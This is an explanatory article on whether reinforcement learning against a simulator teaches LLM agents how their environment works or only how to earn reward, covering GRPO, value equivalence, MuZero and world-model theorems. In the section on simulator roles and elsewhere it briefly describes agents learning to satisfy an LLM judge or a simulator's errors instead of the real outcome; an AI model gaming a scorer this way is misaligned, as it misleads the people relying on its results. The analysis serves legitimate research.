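# Does reinforcement learning with a simulator teach an LLM agent how its environment works, or only how to earn the reward?

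## What would it mean for an agent to learn the dynamics and not just the reward?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that has learned to continue text by training on a very large body of writing, a first stage called pretraining. The model becomes an agent when a developer connects it to an environment, such as a website, a booking system or a text game, where it reads observations and issues actions over several turns. Reinforcement learning improves an agent by trial and error. The agent attempts a task, a scoring rule grades the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the agent's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make well-graded behaviour more frequent. Because real environments can be expensive to build and run, some developers train agents in a simulator instead, which may itself be a language model that writes the environment's replies.

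Agents generally score higher after reinforcement learning with a simulator, but the higher score alone doesn't show what they learned. An agent may have learned what its actions cause, so that it could predict what will happen to a mug in a microwave. Or it may have learned only that certain commands tend to earn reward when certain words appear in the task, which is reward fitting.

Researchers usually discuss this question in terms of "world models", a loose term. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes a narrow usage from a broad one. In the narrow usage, a world model is a learned rule for how states follow from actions, together with a predictor of reward. The broad usage covers almost any general-purpose simulator that can support "what if" reasoning. The narrow usage is more useful here because it separates the rule for how states follow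 from actions from the prediction of reward.

### The parts of a task

A text-based household game illustrates the parts of an environment. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of such games, now commonly used to test LLM agents. In one sample game, the agent stands in a bathroom, reads a list of the drawers, countertops and basins around it, and has to put a clean cloth in the bathtub. It opens a drawer and finds a candle. It then goes to the countertop, sees two cloths, takes one to the sink, cleans it, carries it to the bathtub and puts it in, which wins the game.

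The **state**, s, is everything that is true at a given moment. ALFWorld stores it as a list of facts, for example that the player is at the microwave, the microwave is closed and a mug is inside. An **action**, a, is a command such as "open microwave". The **dynamics**, written P(s'|s,a), give the probability of each next state s' when the agent takes action a in state s. Opening the microwave replaces the fact "closed" with "open" and leaves the mug where it was. The **reward**, R, is the score, in this case 1 if a clean cloth ends up in the bathtub and 0 otherwise.

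The agent receives an **observation**, a short text that reveals part of the state, rather than the full list of facts. While the microwave is closed, the observation does not mention the mug. If a command fails, the observation is only "Nothing happens", with no reason given. The agent therefore has to infer the state from its history of observations and actions, and its **policy** is the rule by which it picks the next action given that history. Papers on text agents often do not clearly distinguish state from observation. *EnvRL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses s for the text that the agent reads, so "predicting the next state" there means predicting the next observation.

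The dynamics P don't depend on the goal. The sink cleans a cloth whether the task is to clean a cloth or cool a bottle, and a new task changes only the reward R. A good policy depends on both, since the best action depends on what the actions do and what the task rewards. One can derive a good policy from P and R, but recovering P from a policy is much harder, and the policy may not contain enough information to do it.

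ALFWorld is a programmed environment, meaning that a program exactly applies rules people wrote. A learned simulator is a trained or prompted model that predicts what the environment would return. Much of the evidence on what agents learn comes from programmed text environments, and applying it to learned simulators requires some care.

### How training on reward changes the agent

A widely used method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) set out for mathematical problems. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer receives credit according to how it compares with the others. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, describe the version for agents. The agent makes a group of complete attempts at one task from an identical starting state, and each attempt earns 1 for success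 or 0 for failure. The advantage of attempt i, meaning the credit it receives, is

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the agent tries the cloth task four times and succeeds once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The standard deviation is about 0.43 if it is calculated with the number of attempts as the divisor, as in *Dr. MAS* (2026). The successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25/0.43, or about −0.58. Training makes the actions in the successful attempt more probable and those in the failed attempts less probable, in proportion to these advantages.

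Plain GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same advantage. If the winning attempt included a pointless look into the drawer with the candle, that step also earns +1.73. If a failed attempt cleaned the cloth correctly but then put it in the wrong basin, the cleaning step still gets a negative advantage. This is a coarse signal for episodes that, as Feng and colleagues note, can run to 50 steps and more than 20,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Their method also compares actions that different attempts took from the same state, which makes the credit much more precise. But the credit still comes from reward, not from whether the agent foresaw the result of an action.

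Feng and colleagues warn that dividing by the standard deviation can also give very easy and very hard tasks a disproportionate effect on the weights. A lone success in a group of eight, for example, would receive an advantage of about +2.65, more than in the group of four. When all attempts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, as *MGE-PO* (2026) explains for rewards of 1 and 0. Four failed attempts might contain a hundred examples of what happens when the agent opens, takes, heats or cleans things in that house, but the agent would learn nothing from them through the reward term.

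Wang and colleagues make this complaint about training on outcomes alone. In their statement of the GRPO objective, training raises or lowers the probability of the agent's own actions. The environment's replies enter only as part of the history on which those actions depend, and no term rewards the agent for predicting them. Developers commonly mask the replies out of the loss altogether. The agent may still learn the dynamics as a by-product, since knowing what actions do may be the easiest way to choose good ones.

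The reward objective certainly improves task performance. Wang and colleagues report that a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, solved 4.1% of ALFWorld tasks with prompting alone and 72.8% after GRPO. Those figures are consistent with the model having learned how the environment works or only how to earn the reward.

### The roles of a simulator, and its removal

An LLM can act as the agent or as part of the environment. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists its uses as choosing the actions, computing the reward and computing the next state. Removing a simulator therefore means different things depending on what it computed.

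During training, the simulator stands in for the environment and returns a new observation after each action. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a text world model in the same way, as a function that takes a state and a candidate action and returns the next state as text. The simulator can be taken away in two ways. A developer can move the agent to the real environment, where it still receives a reply to each action and can react without having predicted it. Or a tester can withhold the reply and ask the agent to predict it. Only the second procedure, a prediction probe, directly tests whether the agent has internalised the dynamics, meaning that its own weights hold knowledge of P that it can use without the simulator.

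**Scoring the outcome.** In this role, the simulator judges whether the agent succeeded. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Simia-RL, in which OpenAI's o4-mini both writes the replies to the agent's tool calls and gives the final score of 1 or 0. Removing the judge does not change what the agent reads while it works, because the score arrives only after the attempt. If success falls when a check of the real outcome replaces the judge's score, the agent had learned in part to satisfy the judge.

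The simulator can serve as **a tool at run time**, which the agent consults before it commits to an action. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let agents choose at each step whether to act for real or try the action in the simulator first. They compared this with an "invisible" mode, in which the agents did not know the tool existed. Some agents used the tool in fewer than 1% of cases, and making it available or compulsory sometimes lowered performance, by up to 5%. The agents worked from images as well as text, and in the interactive tasks the tool was an exact copy of the environment, so inaccurate simulation cannot explain the result. If an agent relies on such a tool and does worse once it is removed, that suggests the knowledge was in the tool. But an unchanged score is not evidence that the agent has the knowledge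 if it ignored the tool all along.

### What training could leave in the agent

If an agent performs well after training against a simulator, at least four things could explain it, and they may well occur together.

The agent could have *action habits*, such as finding the object, going to the sink and issuing the command "clean" whenever a task contains the word "clean". It can do this without knowing what a sink does. In early work on ALFWorld, Shridhar and colleagues saw something close to this in their first agents, which picked from a list of valid commands supplied by the game. These agents quickly overfitted, did not learn the preconditions of actions, and never succeeded when transferred to the visual version of the same tasks. The case shows that an agent can appear competent by following habits, but it is weak evidence about LLMs under reinforcement learning because those agents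 were small networks that learned by imitating an expert.

An agent could hold a *compressed state*, a running record of only those facts that affect the reward. For the cloth task, these are where the cloth is and whether it is clean. An agent could do the task perfectly without tracking whether the drawer stays open. This is real knowledge of part of the dynamics, and it can be enough for very strong play. Zidan and colleagues give the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that reached superhuman level with an internal model that predicts only the quantities relevant to planning. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) draws a related distinction for language agents, between reproducing whatever text the environment returns and representing the dynamics that affect the next decision. An agent with a good compressed state might do badly on a probe that scores its prediction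 of the whole next message.

An agent that trains on thousands of replies from an LLM simulator could learn very accurately how the simulator behaves, including its errors. The simulator has to fill gaps in its information. In an example from the Simia-RL work, Li and colleagues show it answering a request for a customer record it has never seen by inventing a plausible email address, date of birth and membership level.

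Finally, the agent could learn the *real environment's regularities*, which is what most people would mean by saying that it knows how its environment works. A perfect simulator has the same regularities, but a learned simulator shares only some of them, so a test that covers only the shared ones can't show which set the agent has learned.

All four have a rival explanation, which is that the agent already had the knowledge from *pretraining* and the reward only taught it to use that knowledge. This is very plausible for a household game, because the internet is full of text about sinks and microwaves. *ProDVI* (2026) relies on such prior knowledge. It gives an LLM a description of an environment, asks it to analyze how each action changes the next observation, and then has it turn the analysis into a Python program that predicts the next observation. The results from Wang and colleagues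 also support this explanation. The untrained model that solved 4.1% of ALFWorld tasks solved 12.8% when a different prompt had it write out its reasoning before each action, and a larger model in the same family went from 14.8% to 31.2%. No weights changed, so the models must already have had some usable knowledge that the plain prompt didn't bring out.

Similarly, *DeepSeekMath* found in 2024 that reinforcement learning made a model's most frequent answer to mathematics problems correct more often, but did not raise pass@k, the share of problems it solved at least once in k attempts. The paper interpreted this to mean that training had made correct answers more frequent without adding fundamental ability. The result comes from one model on single-turn problems, so it does not show whether the same holds for agents over many turns.

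The possibilities lead to different behavior when the situation changes. The table shows what to expect under each when an agent trained on cleaning tasks faces a new goal, an action it never tried in training, or a changed rule.

| What the agent holds | New goal | Untried action | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action habits | Fails, unless an old routine happens to fit | No real prediction, only resemblance to commands that paid | Repeats the old routine |
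| Compressed state | Succeeds if the goal depends on the same facts | Predicts the effect on those facts and little else | Registers the change only if it touches those facts |
| Simulator's regularities | Plans well in the simulator, and in reality where the two agree | Predicts what the simulator would reply | Expects the simulator's old rule, and can work out the consequences of a new one once told |
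| Real environment's regularities | Plans well in reality | Predicts correctly if a rule it has learned covers the action | Expects the old real rule, and can work out the consequences of a new one once told |
| Pretrained knowledge | Does well in familiar settings | Predicts what common sense suggests, before training as well as after | Does well if the new rule is the ordinary one, badly if it is strange |

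In the column on changed rules, the informative behavior comes after the agent has seen evidence of the change. If someone disconnects the water, even an agent with a model of the sink will expect it to clean the cloth until there is some sign that it won't, so this mistake does not show that the agent lacked a model. Once it has read that the sink is dry, an agent that understands what the sink was for should look for water elsewhere and expect every task that needs washing to be affected, whereas an agent with only habits will probably keep issuing the same command.

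Pretraining is the hardest of the five to rule out, because knowledge from it is enough to pass nearly every test in a familiar setting. A tester can ask the model the same questions before training and count only the improvement, or can use an environment whose rules contradict common sense, such as one where the fridge heats food. A model that predicts correctly in such an environment, without being told the rule in its prompt, must have learned the rule from experience there.

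### Why the difference matters in practice

The most direct benefit of learning the dynamics is that the agent can reuse them for new goals. A developer who wants a household agent to cool things as well as clean them can keep everything the agent knows about fridges, doors and carrying objects, and change only the goal. An agent that has learned only habits needs new training for each new kind of task. Knowing the dynamics also helps an agent foresee consequences that the reward doesn't count. Qian and colleagues give the example of a robot that opens a window to let out smoke, without anticipating that the wind will blow loose papers into a spill. If the reward depended only on clearing the smoke, the robot would still earn all of it. An agent that knows only what affects the reward couldn't foresee the problem, and a developer couldn't detect that gap from the score alone.

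The other practical concern is how the agent behaves where the simulator differs from the real environment. In their survey of text world models, Li and colleagues identify a recurring failure in training against free-form LLM simulators. As the agent explores situations the simulator was not built for, the simulator's replies drift away from anything the real environment would return. The agent still receives rewards. Suppose a simulated airline system accepts a refund request without a booking number, and the real one rejects it. An agent that has learned only habits will send the incomplete request and may send it again. An agent that has learned the simulator faithfully will do the same, and will also confidently predict that the refund has gone through. This second agent would get full marks on a probe that treats the simulator's replies as the correct answers.

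## Must an agent that earns high reward have a model of the dynamics?

An agent with a single goal does not need a model of the dynamics to earn high reward. For example, in each of two imaginary kitchens, an agent holds a dirty cloth and takes one action before the episode ends. It can put the cloth in the sink, in a box on the left or in a box on the right. The sink cleans the cloth in both kitchens, but the effects of the two boxes are swapped from one kitchen to the other.

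| Action | Result in kitchen A | Result in kitchen B |
|---|---|---|
| Use the sink | Clean cloth | Clean cloth |
| Use the left box | Hot cloth | Cold cloth |
| Use the right box | Cold cloth | Hot cloth |

The task is to clean the cloth, with a reward of 1 for a clean cloth and 0 for anything else. The best policy in both kitchens is to use the sink. Every policy also scores the same in A as in B, because an agent that uses the sink with probability q earns q on average, however it splits its other attempts between the boxes. Suppose an agent in training with GRPO makes four attempts and uses the sink once, the left box twice and the right box once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0 in either kitchen, so the advantages are the same too. If the developer masks the environment's replies out of the loss, the weights also change in the same way. Given the same random draws, an agent trained in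 A would then be identical to one trained in B, so its weights couldn't encode that the left box heats things.

The agent had access to that fact, because after using the left box in kitchen A it could read that the cloth was hot. But the reward did not depend on the reply.

If the agent must also heat the cloth, always using the left box for this second goal earns 1 in kitchen A and 0 in kitchen B. A policy that achieves both goals must therefore differ between the kitchens, and an observer who sees which box the agent picks can tell where it trained. The observer can do this only because there are just two candidate kitchens. If the left box might heat the cloth either nine times in ten or six times in ten, and the right box heats it less often in both cases, the left box is always the best choice. The agent's choice would then show which box heats better, but not how often it works.

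### What a model can leave out

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out in general how much a model can get wrong without harming the plans that depend on it. Their account starts from value functions. A value function v gives each state a number, usually the total reward that the agent can expect from there on. Many planning methods improve these numbers with the Bellman update, which looks one step ahead:

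T_π v(s) = the average of r(s,a) + γ v(s')

The policy π determines the action a, the dynamics determine the next state s', and γ discounts later reward. Two models are **value equivalent** for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same update for every policy and every function in those sets, even if they differ in every other way.

Suppose a value function gives 1 to a clean cloth and 0 to a hot or cold one. Ignoring immediate rewards, the update for the policy "use the left box" is 0 in both kitchens, because the box leads to a hot cloth in kitchen A and a cold one in kitchen B, and both have value 0. A planner whose only goal is clean cloths could therefore use a model of either kitchen. If the value function instead gives 1 to a hot cloth and 0 to the rest, the update for the same policy is γ in kitchen A and 0 in kitchen B, so the two models are no longer equivalent.

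Adding policies and value functions leaves fewer models equivalent to the true environment. Grimm and colleagues prove that only a perfect model is equivalent under every policy and every value function. They also show that with |S| states, |A| actions, m suitably independent policies and k independent value functions, the equivalent models form a set of dimension at most |S|(|S||A| − mk). The kitchens have four states (dirty, clean, hot and cold) and three actions. Three policies that between them cover every action give a bound of 4 × (12 − 3k), which is 24 with two value functions, 12 with three and zero with four. With only two policies the bound never falls below 16, because adding value functions can't determine what an action does if the policies don't try it separately from the others.

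A model that leaves out some of the dynamics can even make planning better. When Grimm and colleagues limited model complexity in small navigation and control tasks, models fitted to preserve values led to better policies than models fitted to predict the next state. The better planner could well do worse on a prediction probe. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise distinguishes a model that is sufficient for a restricted set of policies and values from one that can generate what the environment would do.

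These results describe what a planner needs from an explicit model. They don't show that an LLM agent, which usually has no separate model, will discard information a planner doesn't need. An agent may learn more than its reward requires, but we can't infer from the reward that it did.

### MuZero away from its usual behaviour

MuZero, which plays games, is the best-known program that plans with a value-preserving model. Its network turns a game position into a set of internal numbers and predicts how each action changes them. The network is trained to predict reward, value and policy, but not the next screen or board. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) connects this training to a form of value equivalence that requires a model to give the right long-run value for each policy, but not to match every one-step update.

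He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested whether MuZero's trained model was value equivalent. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then gave the learned model sequences of actions and compared the total reward it predicted with the total those actions earned in the real game. The predictions were close to perfect over one or two steps, but the error grew with the length of the sequence. This happened even when the actions came from the agent's own policy, so the model was not fully value equivalent even for the behaviour that had produced its training data.

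The researchers also ranked every possible short sequence of actions by how likely the agent was to take it. The model's error was larger for less likely sequences. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training gave very inaccurate evaluations of the better policies that the same agents developed later, so searching in the early models could not have found those policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because the sequences there were too short for policies to differ much in reward.

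This made the model less useful for planning. MuZero normally plans with a tree search, guided by a "policy prior" that steers it towards actions the agent already favours. When He and colleagues removed the prior, searching the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much less well than searching an exact model of the game, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior restored, the search stayed mostly among familiar actions, where the model was more accurate.

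The study is old and used small networks in three simple games, so its numbers don't transfer to language models. But its test was less demanding than a prediction probe. The model had to predict only reward, and it still failed on actions that the agent rarely took. If reward training has a similar effect on LLM agents, their predictions would be most reliable for the actions they usually take, and a probe built from an agent's own successful attempts would overstate how well it predicts its environment.

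### How competence at many goals gives the dynamics away

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent succeeds at a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals, the environment's transition probabilities can be recovered from its policy. They contrast this with Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation because the world can serve as its own model. They also distinguish their result from the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, which many people take to prove that anything able to control a system must be a model of it. They point out that a policy that takes the same action in every state can satisfy that theorem.

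Their own result assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its rules stay fixed, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and follows a deterministic policy, which chooses actions based on a goal and the history so far. A goal consists of sub-goals to achieve in order, each of which must come about now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also include alternatives, such as "fix the machine or find an engineer". The **depth** n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

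The **failure rate** δ is a "regret bound", a limit on how far the agent can fall short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest achievable probability. If the best possible agent achieves a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

For any such agent with n greater than 1, the policy fully determines an estimate P̂ of the transition probabilities, with an error of at most

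|P̂_ss'(a) − P_ss'(a)| ≤ √[ 2 P_ss'(a) (1 − P_ss'(a)) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

where P_ss'(a) is another way to write P(s'|s,a). When δ is small and n is large, the error scales as O(δ/√n) + O(1/n). The model becomes more accurate as the agent fails less often or handles deeper goals.

The proof is a procedure for reading a probability out of the agent's choices:

1. The tester picks a state s, an action a and an outcome s', and wants to know how often a leads from s to s'. The tester also picks a different action b, to use as a signal.
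2. The tester sets a number of attempts N and a threshold k, and offers the agent two ways to succeed. It can take action a immediately and then try a in state s a total of N times, with outcome s' occurring at most k times. Or it can take action b immediately and then make the same N attempts, with s' occurring more than k times.
3. The agent's first action shows which alternative it has chosen. The tester doesn't need to let it continue.
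4. The tester repeats the offer with k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and records k*, the first threshold at which the agent takes action a.
5. The estimate of the probability is k*/N.

The agent can't control how the attempts turn out, so it is in effect betting on the number of successes. A perfect agent bets on the more likely side and switches sides at the median number of successes, which is close to N times the true probability of success.

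Suppose a faulty sink cleans a cloth 70% of the time, and the agent can dirty the cloth again between attempts. With ten attempts, the binomial distribution gives these chances:

| Threshold k | At most k successes | More than k successes | A perfect agent's first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | b |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | b |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | a |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | a |

The agent switches at 7, and the estimate is 7/10, which happens to be exactly right. Ten attempts correspond to a goal depth of 2 × 10 + 1 = 21, so with δ = 0 the theorem guarantees an error of no more than √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 0.145. An agent with δ = 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8 and still meet its failure rate. The estimate would then lie between 0.6 and 0.8, within a guaranteed error of about 0.205. (The pseudocode that Richens and colleagues provide subtracts one half from k* before dividing,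 which would give 0.65 for the perfect agent.)

The procedure can miss rare outcomes entirely. If the sink floods the kitchen once in fifty uses, the chance of no flood in ten attempts is about 82%. A perfect agent would bet on "at most zero floods" from the start, as it would if the sink never flooded, so the procedure would estimate the probability of a flood as zero. With ten attempts, any probability below about 6.7% gives the same estimate. The theorem therefore does not rule out a highly competent agent that is ignorant of rare events, including dangerous ones.

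### The experiment, and agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents at each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. Every agent violated the theorem's assumption because it failed completely at some goals at every depth (δ = 1), so the theorem gave no useful worst-case guarantee. But the average error of the recovered probabilities still fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which the agent's average failure rate stayed within 0.04. This suggests that good average performance can be enough for the procedure to work in practice.

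The accuracy of the tester's estimate depended mostly on how much experience the agent had, and asking harder questions couldn't make up for a lack of it. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. Raising the depth to 600 reduced the error for the agents trained on 10,000 steps only to 0.031.

However, these agents were built with a model. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with them, and the procedure recovered those estimates from the agent's choices without access to the model. The experiment shows that the extraction works on imperfect agents, but not that training on reward alone produces a model.

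A second theorem in the same work covers agents that pursue only immediate goals, where the desired state must follow directly from the first action. Even a perfect agent's choices reveal nothing about the size of any transition probability in this case. They depend only on which action is most likely to produce the desired state, and any pattern of choices is compatible with an environment in which all actions work equally well, with any shared probability of success. The choice between boxes in the kitchen had the same weakness. To estimate a transition probability, the tester has to make the agent weigh one chance against another over many attempts.

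### Why the two theories agree

Value equivalence and the theorem of Richens and colleagues seem to give opposite answers because they start from different sets of goals. Many different models support the same best policy for a single goal, but only models close to the true one support the best policies for enough goals of the right kind. Grimm and colleagues reach the same conclusion when they include all policies and value functions. The theorem is stated for all goals up to depth n, but Richens and colleagues note that their proof uses only a small family of either-or goals for each transition. However, these goals are peculiar, such as getting a clean cloth at most seven times out of ten, and no ordinary training set would include them.

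The theorem also uses "model" in a weak sense. It shows only that someone with full access to the policy could calculate the transition probabilities from it. An enormous table listing the right first action for every goal would qualify, though nobody would expect it to answer a question about what the sink does. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the model exists in the policy, not that the agent plans with it. An agent could therefore have a model in this sense and still fail a prediction probe. An agent that knows the dynamics but plans badly might pass the probe, even though a tester could recover very little from its choices.

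### Certifying one transition at a time

The hardest assumption to accept is that one failure rate holds for every goal. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no imperfect agent can keep such a guarantee at all depths, at least if its policy depends only on the current state and the goal. If an agent achieves some goal 95% as often as the best possible agent, then it achieves a goal that requires doing the same thing 14 times in a row, returning to the start in between, only about 49% as often (0.95^14). For any δ below 1, enough repetitions will break the guarantee. The earlier theorem still holds, because it fixes the depth in advance, but its premise gets harder to satisfy at the depths where its conclusion is strongest.

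Lu and colleagues therefore replace the guarantee for the whole environment with one for a single transition. The tester again offers a choice between two goals, this time "exactly r successes in N attempts" and "exactly r + 1 successes". Each answer narrows the range in which the true probability can lie, provided that the agent really has the failure rate in question. The tester then checks whether the known probability falls within the range. If it does, and the agent switched at some threshold r*, the procedure certifies the transition and returns the estimate (r* + 0.5)/(N + 1). For δ below 0.5, the error is at most

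1 / [2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + [δ / (1 − 2δ)] × P(1 − P)

For the faulty sink, a perfect agent prefers "exactly seven" to both "exactly six" and "exactly eight", so the true probability must lie between 7/11 and 8/11. The estimate is the midpoint, 7.5/11 or about 0.68, which is off by at most about 0.045. For the same ten attempts, the general bound of Richens and colleagues allows an error of up to 0.145.

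Lu and colleagues report an even larger advantage at n = 100, where their bound is 0.67% and the older one is 5.31%. This comparison somewhat favors their method because their n counts attempts, which makes the goals 2n + 1 sub-goals deep, whereas n in the older bound is the depth itself. Their bound also has a term in δ that doesn't shrink as the number of attempts grows, so the older bound becomes tighter at great depth if the agent has a substantial failure rate. They claim an advantage only when δ is small and n is moderate.

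The more serious limitation is that the check needs the true probability, or a very good estimate of it. It can show where an agent's choices agree with facts the tester already has, but it can't discover unknown dynamics. Lu and colleagues make no claim about transitions that fail the check, because the agent may have had the wrong model or may have planned badly with the right one. They also prove that when an agent does poorly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment under which the same behaviour looks competent, so behaviour alone can't distinguish a poor planner from a good planner with false beliefs.

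Their demonstration used a maze with 625 states. When they put a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent reliably found both by a near-optimal route. It wandered and often got stuck in loops when they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. As in the earlier experiment, the agent planned with an explicit model estimated from limited experience. The result therefore supports using certification to find the reliable parts of a model that an agent is known to have, but it does not show whether a model-free agent would have a model.

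### What carries over to a language-model agent

An LLM agent trained with GRPO on a few kinds of household task, with one scorer that checks the final state, has shown competence only at a narrow range of goals. The theorem of Richens and colleagues therefore doesn't imply that the agent has a model of the dynamics. Its tasks take many steps, so it isn't limited to immediate goals, but an agent can also complete such tasks through habits of action, without a model.

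Several other assumptions fail too. A text agent doesn't see the full state, as with the mug in the closed microwave, and Richens and colleagues say they don't know what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables. Many environments also contain steps that the agent can't undo. An airline agent may be unable to reverse a refund, which would make the repeated attempts in the procedure impossible. The requirement of a deterministic policy is easier to meet, because a developer can make the model always choose its most probable output.

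Ordinary software is easier to test than the general case when its actions have certain outcomes. If opening the microwave always works, the probability is 1 and the error bound is zero, so the agent only has to avoid choosing an impossible option, not compare close odds. An LLM agent also accepts goals in words, so a tester could write the either-or goals into its prompt and read its first command. A clear switch in the right place would be good evidence that its policy reflects the dynamics. An erratic answer would be hard to interpret, because the agent might know how the sink behaves and still be confused by a long, artificial instruction.

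The more local idea in *World Models in Pieces* carries over best to LLM agents. An agent's reward depends heavily on some transitions and not at all on others. If reward training teaches dynamics at all, the agent should learn most about the steps that determined success, such as whether the sink cleans the cloth, and less about the drawers and appliances that no task required. Training on more varied goals should broaden what it learns. This is a prediction from the theory and not yet a finding about LLM agents. Experiments in which reward depends on the state of a hidden automaton (a small rule-following machine that the agent never sees directly) test one part of it, and tests with new goals and changed rules address another. Changing the rules is the more demanding test, since Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to a new environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing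 new goals in the old one.

The theory also can't show whether the knowledge came from pretraining. If the LLM already knew what sinks do, the procedure would recover the correct probability before any training on reward.

The theorem's procedure recovers the dynamics of whatever environment the agent is competent in, so if an agent achieves a wide range of goals in a learned simulator, the procedure will recover the simulator's dynamics, including its errors. Certification has the same problem when the tester takes the reference probability from the simulator, which Lu and colleagues list as a possible source. An agent could then earn a certificate for a transition that doesn't exist in the real environment, such as the refund without a booking number.

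## How is an agent tested once the simulator is taken away?

The most direct test of what an agent knows about the dynamics is the prediction probe, in which the agent predicts the environment's reply. It doesn't need the artificial either-or goals of the theory, and it works on any agent that can write text. But the result depends heavily on which versions of the agent the tester compares, which transitions the questions cover and how the answers are scored.

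Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, used a typical prompt to test agents in ALFWorld and in ScienceWorld, a text game about simple science experiments. The prompt contains the task, the history of observations and actions, the current observation and the action just taken. The agent is told to reason step by step and then predict the next observation. The simulator doesn't reply during the test, so a correct prediction has to come from the agent's weights or the prompt. The prompt can already contain the answer, since an agent that opened the same microwave earlier in the episode can copy the earlier observation.

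Both games are programmed environments, so their true response is always available. If the agent trained against a learned simulator, the correct answers should still come from the real environment.

### Which versions of the agent to compare

At least three checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) should answer the same questions. The first is the base model before any RL or prediction training, which shows how much of the score comes from pretraining. Before any training in ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, already predicted 45.75% of the transitions correctly in tests by Che and colleagues. The second checkpoint is the agent after policy RL. The third is a copy of the base model after prediction training, which shows how well a model of that size can do. If this copy does no better than the base model, the probe is probably faulty, and a low score for the policy-trained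 agent means little.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, show how high this ceiling can be. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 40,000 recorded ALFWorld episodes, and it then predicted the environment's next reply exactly 99.87% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of seven commercial models tested without training or examples, reached 64.73%. However, both figures come from models that were given a full description of the household at the start, including things an agent can't see, such as the contents of a closed drawer. An agent with only its own observations couldn't reach 99.87%, so a fair ceiling requires a model with the same inputs as the agent.

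Some designs add further checkpoints. *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026) includes a model trained first on prediction and then with policy RL, which shows whether the reward training erases what the model had learned. Che and colleagues add agents trained on mismatched observations or random rewards, to test whether better prediction makes agents act better.

### Which transitions to ask about

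The questions should be the same held-out transitions for every checkpoint. Che and colleagues used 1,200 per environment, none of which appeared in the training episodes. In ALFWorld, half came from the game's in-domain test set and half from its out-of-domain set.

Testing each agent only on its own path inflates the trained agent's score. A trained agent issues fewer commands that fail, so the questions along its path are easier. In ALFWorld experiments by Che and colleagues, with a list of valid commands in the prompt, 63% of the base model's steps led to no executed action, compared with 19% after prediction training. Always predicting that a command will work would therefore be right about success or failure on 37% of the base model's steps and 81% of the trained agent's, so the score would more than double without the agent having learned anything about kitchens.

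The agent's own path also covers the actions it knows best. MuZero's predictions were worst for actions it rarely took, and something similar seems to happen with LLMs. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) found that LLMs that predict events involving several actors misjudge the effects of actions that nobody took. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), Yu, Peng and colleagues trained agents on predictions about their own episodes. They acknowledge that such episodes may contain too few rare failures and exploratory actions. A test set therefore needs at least four kinds of transition.

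| Kind of transition | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| One the trained agent would visit | It cleans a dirty cloth at the sink | Whether it can predict the steps that earn its reward |
| One it would avoid | It puts the dirty cloth in the fridge | Whether its knowledge extends beyond its routine |
| A failed action | It tries to take a mug from a closed microwave | Whether it knows the preconditions of actions |
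| Alternatives from one state | At the closed microwave, it opens the door or walks to the sink | Whether its prediction depends on the action, not only on the situation |

In a programmed environment, the tester can collect the alternatives by replaying an episode up to a chosen point and issuing a different command. Commands to which the trained policy gives a low probability produce the transitions it avoids. Some failed actions are harder to recognise than others, and *CWM* (2026), a system that learns to recognise feasible actions in ScienceWorld, grades them by difficulty. The easy ones have no effect, such as pushing an immovable object. Harder ones make sense in a different task, such as heating water when the task is to cool it. The hardest change a single important word in a valid command.

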